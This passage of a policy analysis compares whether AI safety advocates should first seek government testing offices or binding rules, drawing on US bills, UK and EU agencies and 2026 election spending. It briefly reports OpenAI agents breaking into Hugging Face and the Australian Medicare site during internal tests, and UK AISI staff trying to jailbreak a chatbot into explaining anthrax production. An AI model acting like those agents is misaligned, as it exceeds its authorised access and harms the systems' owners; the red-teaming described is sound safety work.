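The last three come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which covers the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection to each.

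A group that defeats preemption only keeps the laws and opportunities it already had, and its staff have less time for the next proposal. Federal filings can't show how much time groups spent fighting preemption. But the public record of 2024 is mostly about institutes and new bills, and much of the record from mid-2025 onward is about protecting what states had done.

### The same groups in 2026

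ARI continued to support government capacity. In February 2026 Carson endorsed the Senate bill to codify CAISI, as did Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety-focused advocacy group. Senator Young's office published their statements in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). Carson wrote about scientific breakthroughs and American leadership, much as he had in 2024. Steinhauser argued that leadership "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted", and he asked Congress to follow the bill with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families.

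In June, Obernolte and Trahan's draft of the Great American AI Act combined much more funding for CAISI with the three-year freeze on state laws, so ARI had to say how much it valued the office. ARI had called a more modest authorization of the office the most important AI measure of 2024.

ARI opposed the draft. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Roll Call reported that ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts days before the draft came out, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Steinhauser praised the draft's bipartisan authorship and its attention to catastrophic risk, but he thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also rejected any attempt to restrict states, according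 to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

This is the best evidence of how safety groups rank the two kinds of measure, because accepting the office meant accepting preemption. ARI and the Alliance put the states' freedom to make rules ahead of a well-funded CAISI. But this is only one case, and the sponsors had published the draft to collect comments, so a group that attacked it may settle for something similar later. ARI also had a good chance of getting the office without preemption, as the progress of H.R. 9363 soon showed.

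The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety duties in July, won a warmer response from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private organisations as a way to verify AI safety. Fathom's support is unsurprising, since the bill uses its model. But Fathom (2026) also asked for stronger government tools, so that officials could make companies fix gaps in their safety work early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". It wanted both private verifiers and a public office with more authority over developers.

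Trahan's November outline would let stronger state laws survive, which addresses much of Carson's objection about the ceiling. ARI's refusal may have helped bring about this change, but Trahan had faced opposition from many sides and her party had just won the House. Advocates can't tell from this episode how much they influenced the change.

### Requests to the incoming Congress

With Democrats about to control both chambers, the groups disagree on who should act. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2 December 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must act decisively now because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. ARI has spent eighteen months defending the states' role. The two positions are compatible, since Congress can pass a law without blocking state laws, but companies that want preemption also argue that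 AI is a national matter.

Trump's veto will limit what any of them can get. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees that as an opening for "light-touch" legislation. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and that this part of the debate could move quickly. If he is right, information may become the request that companies and safety groups can make together, as the AI Safety Institute was in 2024.

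The more ambitious requests have also reached Congress. Crowell & Moring describe some bipartisan support for bills that range from mandating kill switches to banning superintelligence, and one incoming Democrat, William Lawrence of Michigan, has called for a pause on AI development. In 2023 calls for a pause came mostly from campaigners, and the idea is still far from having majority support.

Small groups don't yet know whom to lobby. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues.

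### Requests and results

| Group | Date | Request | Type | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | Six-month pause on training the most powerful models | Rule | No laboratory or government adopted it |
| Center for AI Policy | April 2024, revised April 2025 | Permits, later audits, with an office able to block models | Rule that needs capacity | Never introduced in Congress; the group closed |
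| ARI, BSA, Center for AI Safety and others | April 2024 | $48 million for NIST's AI work | Capacity | AI Safety Institute stayed at $10 million |
| ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council | July and October 2024 | A statute for the AI Safety Institute | Capacity | Two committees agreed; no floor vote |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action | 2024 | SB 1047 | Rule | Governor vetoed it |
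| Center for AI Policy | October 2024 | Statutory backing for federal reporting | Information | Congress did not act; the rule lapsed |
| Encode, Economic Security Action California, Secure AI Project | 2025 | SB 53 | Mostly information | Became law |
| ARI, Encode and others | 2025 | Removal of the state-law moratorium | Defence of state rules | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence | Rule | No government adopted it |
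| ARI, Alliance for Secure AI | February 2026 | A statute for CAISI | Capacity | Pending |
| ARI, Alliance for Secure AI | June 2026 | No freeze on state laws | Defence of state rules | Sponsors narrowed the freeze; new bill pending |
| Fathom | July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, with stronger government tools | Rule that needs capacity | Pending |

The table doesn't clearly show that either kind of request succeeds more often. Safety groups won one state disclosure law and a defensive vote in the Senate. Their requests for a federal office have the broadest support of anything on the list but have produced no statute after nearly three years. The requests also differ in how much they ask for, and a ban on superintelligence is less likely to succeed than a request for $48 million.

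### What the groups and their donors paid for

Election spending is stronger evidence of what groups want than a signature, and most of it went toward people who favor rules. Carson also co-founded Public First, a political funding network that supports stricter oversight of AI. By its own count, the network put more than $63 million into the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is over six times what CAISI receives in a year.

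Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a rival network that wants light federal regulation, spent $8 million against him, and he lost the primary in June. Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, and both won House seats. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed were elected.

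All three had backed binding state laws, so the network's donors evidently cared about rules. But the donors did not have to choose between rules and government capacity, because a member of Congress who supports mandatory audits will probably also vote to expand CAISI.

The money also came largely from one developer. According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and the company's chief executive and some of its researchers gave to the network's political committees. The spending therefore reflects the views of Anthropic, which already supports compulsory testing, at least as much as those of independent safety groups.

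Public First tried to help both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage names one exception, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The losses matter for binding rules in particular because advocates need Republican votes to override a veto.

Supporters of a government testing office, including those who signed the 2024 letters, may still oppose the rules it might one day enforce. OpenAI signed two of the letters, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes such rules. These were personal donations, and the company may not share his view, but they are consistent with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047.

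Outside groups mostly fought over primaries. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), both networks largely withdrew from directly supporting candidates in the general election. In March, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, beat a progressive challenger. Because both candidates were Democrats, the result is weak evidence of whether voters want AI rules.

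### Whether groups specialised or switched

Few safety groups asked for only government capacity or only binding rules. The Center for AI Policy, Encode, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute all asked for both a government office and a binding rule in the same period. The organizations that focused on one kind of request were mostly at either end of the debate. Trade associations such as SIIA supported a testing office in both 2024 and 2026, while PauseAI and ControlAI concentrated on stopping the most dangerous AI development.

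ARI changed its emphasis the most. In 2024 it was the main organiser of the campaign for the institute. By 2026 its president was running advertisements and an election network to support state and federal rules, but ARI also endorsed the CAISI bill that year, so it had added to its requests without dropping the old one.

The groups' stated reasons mostly concerned what could pass and what would last. Carson thought authorization was easy and had support in both parties. Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because a president can cancel an executive order, Congress can override a state, and Congress rarely repeals its own laws. For him, durability was a reason to seek a federal statute, whether it built government capacity or set binding rules. None of the groups appears to have published a comparison of what it would take to win an office and what it would take to win a rule, though many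 had experience with both.

### Gaps in the record

Lobbying disclosures don't show how groups divided their effort. Federal lobbyists report one dollar total for each quarter and list the bills and subjects they worked on, but they don't have to break the total down by bill or subject. A group that spent one afternoon on CAISI and three months on preemption can list both in the same way.

The public record also leaves out private bargaining. Congressional offices rarely reveal who suggested a clause, and a group may privately accept a weaker measure while publicly asking for a stronger one. Much of the evidence on the Center for AI Policy comes from Green-Lowe's appeal for donations, in which he had an incentive to present its work favorably. New York's records show less than California's about which outside groups shaped a bill, so Encode's part in the RAISE Act is easier to establish than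 anyone else's.

Even the figures for election spending differ. Gage counted $44.4 million in independent spending by safety groups and allied populist committees, using federal records up to 6 November. Public First's own total for its network alone is almost $19 million higher. Part of the difference may be that Gage counted only independent spending, which is one kind of political spending. Committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports.

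## Which to seek first when each needs the other

Governments' experience is more useful than advocacy groups' records for judging which order works better, because most groups asked for an office and a rule at about the same time. Britain built a testing office and still has no law for it to enforce, while the European Union passed a law and then had to staff an office to enforce it.

### Britain's office without a law

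UK AISI opened in November 2023 with no power to compel companies. It has since outlasted two prime ministers and survived a change of governing party. Mint's *AI oversight* described it as the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. At that rate, the £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so it is probably a multi-year settlement rather than an addition to the annual budget.

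At $1.30 to the pound, that budget is between eight and nine times CAISI's, or just under six times if CAISI's federal loan counts. Leaving out the loan is better for comparing regular funding, while including it is better for comparing what the offices can spend now. Without the loan, the ratio would reach ten if UK AISI's budget were about £77 million. The extra £120 million in October's budget should take UK AISI past that, even if the government spreads the money over ten years.

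The gap in staff is smaller. Transformer put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. Some of the British money goes to outside researchers, including more than £15 million in grants, according to the AI Security Institute.

British governments have found it easy to add capacity. Industry wanted the institute to grow. The technology trade association techUK had asked for the increase before the budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the result "a welcome win". The budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

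UK AISI has spent its money on research that legislators could use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a visit in May during which four experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, then turned to a custom algorithm when it refused. The institute has also estimated that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models at hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This matters to anyone drafting a rule for closed models, because similar hacking ability would be freely available within months unless the rule also covered open ones.

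The institute's influence was clearest on 30 November 2026, when it published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In it, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and said they believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read that conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

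In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a law on frontier AI, although his party had won the 2024 election promising binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models.

The one bill in that statement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would make essential services, data centres and IT contractors report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. That duty falls on the victim rather than on the developer whose model carried out the attack. The bill doesn't cover government services either, although an apparently AI-assisted attack on the work and pensions ministry had forced some offline the week before. Ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

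Burnham does want other governments to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should check how developers manage risks. Britain could impose both duties at home. He hopes to conclude the agreement at a summit in November 2027, four years after UK AISI opened, but he conceded that the world can't wait until then to act.

### Europe's law before its staff

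The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators added the duties on general-purpose models later. The AI Office opened in early 2024, a few months before the Act became law. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and tell a developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

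The staff for this work is fairly small. The Commission counted more than 125 people in the AI Office in 2025, but many of them promote research, robotics and the use of AI in industry. Those who work on the Act have to do the following:

- Read developers' safety documents and write guidance on what the law requires.
- Evaluate models, or hire outsiders to do it.
- Respond to warnings from a panel of independent scientists.
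- Coordinate with national authorities in 27 countries.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff but none of these legal duties. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed giving the AI Office more to supervise, including AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Four months is too short to judge how the office uses its powers, especially since officials can request documents without announcing it. Fines would be the most visible step, but they may take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined the company two years later. At that pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come no earlier than August 2028.

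The Act had some effect before anyone could enforce it. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers signed the Code of Practice, which sets out a way to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the leading companies committed to detailed safety practices a year before they could be fined. They knew when enforcement would start, whereas British companies have been promised a bill but have never known when it would be enforced.

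The timetable also gave the Commission two years after the Act became law to recruit for the office before the Commission's powers began. Supporters of building capacity first are right that recruiting takes years, but a legislature can allow for this by passing a law and delaying the date when the powers it grants take effect.

### How much the two cases prove

Britain's record shows that an office without powers can win a prime minister's attention. Three years without a law is too small a sample to conclude that this attention doesn't lead to legislation. If Parliament had a 25% chance of passing a frontier AI law each year, three years without one would happen about 42% of the time, and the chance of a law within any four-year period would be 68%. At 50% a year, three years without a law would happen only about 13% of the time. The record is therefore evidence against a very high chance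 of a law, but it is little evidence either way about a moderate one.

Several things besides the order of events could explain the difference:

- London is home to Google DeepMind, and UK AISI has hired people who worked there and at OpenAI. A government without a frontier laboratory nearby might spend the same money and get a weaker office.
- British ministers reportedly held back their bill in 2025 partly to stay close to the Trump administration. They might have done the same without a testing institute.
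- The EU's duties on general-purpose models joined a bill that was already moving. Advocates starting from nothing would have needed far more political capital.
- A company can ignore one medium-sized country's rules by releasing its model elsewhere. It is much more costly to give up a market of 27 countries.

The two cases also affect each other. The EU's Code generally expects developers of the riskiest models to bring in outside evaluators, and UK AISI is one of the few organisations able to do this work. Companies may therefore cooperate with UK AISI, which has no power to compel them, partly because of binding European law. If so, Britain's experience makes such an office look more effective than it would be if no government had passed a law like the EU's.

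Neither sequence transfers neatly to the United States. CAISI's funding and leadership are insecure, while UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister. The EU's example is more useful for designing a law, because a two-year gap between passing a law and enforcing it doesn't depend on European politics. But opponents can use such a gap to weaken the law, as they did in Colorado.

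### A review that lapses when the reviewers are late

The American AI Security Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill for a 30-day NSA review before an AI model's release, could be strict or weak depending on the staff who carry it out. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would define which models the law covers, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans, and a substantial change to a model would require a new review. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

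The duty to follow those recommendations makes this one of the strongest rules before Congress. But a developer may release its model anyway if the government misses the deadline, so how well the rule works depends on how many reviewers the NSA has. Suppose five developers each submit six models or major updates a year, and a team of reviewers needs 30 days for each. One team could finish about 12 of the 30 reviews a year. Three teams could handle them all, but six submissions a year would reach the public without a completed review if there were two teams, and 18 would if there were only one.

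The extension helps when several models arrive together, but it doesn't let a team finish more reviews in a year. With three teams and eight models arriving in the same week, the NSA could finish three reviews by day 30 and three more by day 60, and the last two models would be released unreviewed. Companies choose their own release dates, so a developer that feared an unfavorable review could wait for a busy month. Reviewers under pressure could also meet the deadline by doing shallow reviews.

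American merger law uses a similar deadline with some success. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and they can go ahead if officials do nothing. Officials let most deals through and study a few percent in depth. They can also sue after a merger is complete. An AI review would be harder to run this way because few frontier models are routine, and no one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

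The US Food and Drug Administration uses the opposite default, since a company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Slow reviews kept products off the market, so drug companies had a reason to want more reviewers, and in 1992 they accepted a law that charged them fees to help pay for those reviewers. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill gives AI companies no such reason. If the NSA is short of staff, a developer can release its model sooner, or at least without having to change it. Only safety advocates and the bill's sponsors would have a strong interest in funding the reviewers, and they would have to win that money every year.

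Other spending on security wouldn't fill the gap. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators want to give CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about $77 million more than last year, an increase nearly eight times CAISI's annual funding. That money would help defend hospitals and water systems, but it wouldn't pay for anyone at the NSA to examine a model.

The bill would also fail to cover some of the events that helped build support for it. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* noted that the sponsors announced it amid reports of AI carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site during internal tests, and a review before release doesn't cover a model that the public can't yet use. The same two sponsors have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would work out how organisations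 should track and control agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This capacity measure addresses the danger that their binding rule leaves out.

### Adding hollowing out and the chance of winning

The earlier calculation compared a rule now, worth 40, with an office that first studies which of two dangers is real, worth 80*p* − 5, where *p* is the chance that a matching rule follows in time. The office was the better choice only if *p* exceeded 56%. The calculation assumed that the office would keep working and that advocates were certain to win whichever measure they sought.

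Now suppose there is a 50% chance that an administration hollows out the office, and that a hollowed-out office does no better than chance at choosing between the two rules. Its rule is then worth 40 on average, the same as a guess made today. A working office's rule is worth 80, so the average across both cases is 60. The office is therefore worth 60*p* − 5, which exceeds 40 only if *p* is above 75%.

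The office looks better if it is easier to win than the rule. If advocates can win an office 80% of the time but a rule only 40% of the time, the rule is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 and the office is worth 0.8 × (60*p* − 5), or 48*p* − 4. The office is now better if *p* is above about 42%, even with the risk of hollowing out.

The general formula is *p* > (40*r* + 5) / (80 − 40*h*), where *h* is the chance of hollowing out and *r* is the chance of winning a rule divided by the chance of winning an office. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others keep their values from the 42% case.

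| Input | Value in the 42% case | *p* needed if lower | *p* needed if higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a rule now | 40% | 25% (at 20%) | 58% (at 60%) |
| Chance of winning an office | 80% | 53% (at 60%) | 35% (at 100%) |
| Chance of hollowing out | 50% | 37% (at 30%) | 48% (at 70%) |
| Accuracy of a working office | 90% | 45% (at 80%) | 38% (at 100%) |

The chance of winning a rule now matters most. An advocate whose estimate of it could be off by 20 points in either direction can't tell whether *p* has to be 25% or 58%. The office's accuracy matters least, so advocates should spend more time counting votes than debating how good the office's tests would be.

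The table treats *p* and the chance of winning a rule now as separate, but the same legislators often decide both. If a rule has a 40% chance both today and later, the office is worth 15.2 and the rule 16, which is nearly equal. If the office's findings raise the later chance to 50%, the office is worth 20. If public attention fades and the later chance falls to 20%, the office is worth 5.6. Someone who wants the office first therefore needs a reason to think its work will make legislators more willing to act. Burnham's response to UK AISI's letter is a small piece of evidence that it can.

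Some rules also need an office to enforce them. Suppose a rule without capable staff behind it averts only half the harm it would with them. A rule sought today is then worth 15 if it passes, or 6 given its 40% chance of passing. A hollowed-out office would weaken the follow-up rule in the same way, cutting the follow-up's average value from 60 to 47.5. Even so, the *p* needed drops from 42% to about 26%. Seeking capacity first looks much better for something like the NSA review than for a duty that a prosecutor can enforce from documents.

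A joint package can avoid the second vote. One law could set up an office, impose a rule at once, and let the office replace the rule when it learns which danger is real. The package is worth 90 − 10 − 5 = 75 with a working office and 35 with a hollowed-out one. The average is 55, so the package needs only a 29% chance of passing to beat the stand-alone rule, which has a 40% chance.

That advantage comes from letting the office change the rule. If the legislature alone could change it, and never did, the package would be worth 35 and would need a 46% chance. To get the advantage, Congress would have to delegate this power, which would make the bill harder to pass and easier to challenge in court.

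All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out harm that happens while the office is still studying. The numbers are useful mainly for finding where advocates disagree. Two advocates who accept the model but choose different orders must disagree about at least one input, and they can look for evidence on it.

### When an office should come first

The case for an office is strongest when nobody can write the rule yet. Advocates can test this by drafting the duty in one sentence and asking engineers at two companies whether a particular existing model would break it. If the engineers disagree, and a better definition doesn't settle the disagreement, a court would also struggle to apply the rule. A ban on models that could "escape human control" would probably fail this test today.

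The office also needs to be secure for a few years. An advocate can find out who appoints its director, when that person's term ends and whether its funding is yearly or multi-year. UK AISI does well on these questions and CAISI does badly. UK AISI might be less secure under a government that disliked it, since ministers created it and could close it.

Finally, someone with power should want the findings. The best sign is a past decision that the office's work changed, and the next best is a request from a minister or committee chair for advice by a set date. H.R. 9363 is a modest example, since it calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority and money, according to Transformer. Advocates who support the bill could ask the committee to promise a hearing on the study, so that somebody has to respond to it.

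A crisis can also make an existing office more valuable. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that interest in "suddenly beefing up CAISI" might follow when "some scary thing happens". Doubling the staff of a working office is much easier than creating one during an emergency. But an emergency also makes a strict rule easier to pass, so this argument only supports founding a small office early, which may take little political capital.

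### When a rule should come first

A rule should come first when the danger is familiar and ordinary evidence can prove a breach. For example, a company's own logs would show whether it complied with a duty to keep agents off the open internet during hacking tests. Advocates can ask a former prosecutor what evidence a case would need. The rule can do without a specialist office at first if emails, logs and published documents would be enough, but not if the case would need a new scientific evaluation of the model.

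It also helps if the chance of passing the rule is unusually high and likely to fall. Public concern is a weak sign of this, and a scheduled committee vote is a strong one. After the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson still said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, WLRN reported. Given his position, more public alarm would have done little for a bill in September.

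Another useful sign is a company offering its own draft legislation. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). The bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme. A trade association will find it harder to call these duties unworkable when a leading developer has drafted them.

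But the draft may also be the most that industry will accept. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would override some state laws, including California's, though Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Advocates have to judge whether the draft is strong enough to meet that condition.

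The last condition is an administration that would probably sideline the office's staff. In that case, a rule that state attorneys general or private plaintiffs can enforce is safer, so advocates should read a bill's enforcement clause first.

### When to ask for both together

Seeking a rule and the staff to enforce it together makes sense when the rule would do nothing, or do harm, without the staff. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval. Officials would therefore have to bring evidence about the model to court quickly. Without engineers who had already tested the model, they would probably lose the case or never file it.

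The FRONTIER Act comes closer to providing both rules and capacity. It would impose duties on developers and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license the independent organisations that assess companies, according to WLRN. Companies that ignored an order to suspend dangerous work could face civil or criminal penalties. Funding for the under secretary's staff would still depend on yearly appropriations.

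Packages take more political capital because they involve more people. Saxena reported that the Great American AI Act draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. CAISI's bill went to the Science Committee and the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce. Obernolte said in September that the pieces could be combined again for a floor vote in December. Before supporting such a plan, an advocate should check whether both committee chairs have agreed, and whether the sponsors would still push for the duties if the office alone had the votes to pass.

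Where a single bill isn't possible, a better default can keep the rule from depending entirely on the office. If the NSA misses its deadline, the American AI Security Act could require a licensed outside evaluator to review the model instead of allowing its release. Gottheimer is right that private testers lack the clearances to do everything the NSA can, so this review would be weaker, but the model would still be tested before release. If the developer had to pay for the review, it would also have a reason to want the NSA to finish on time.
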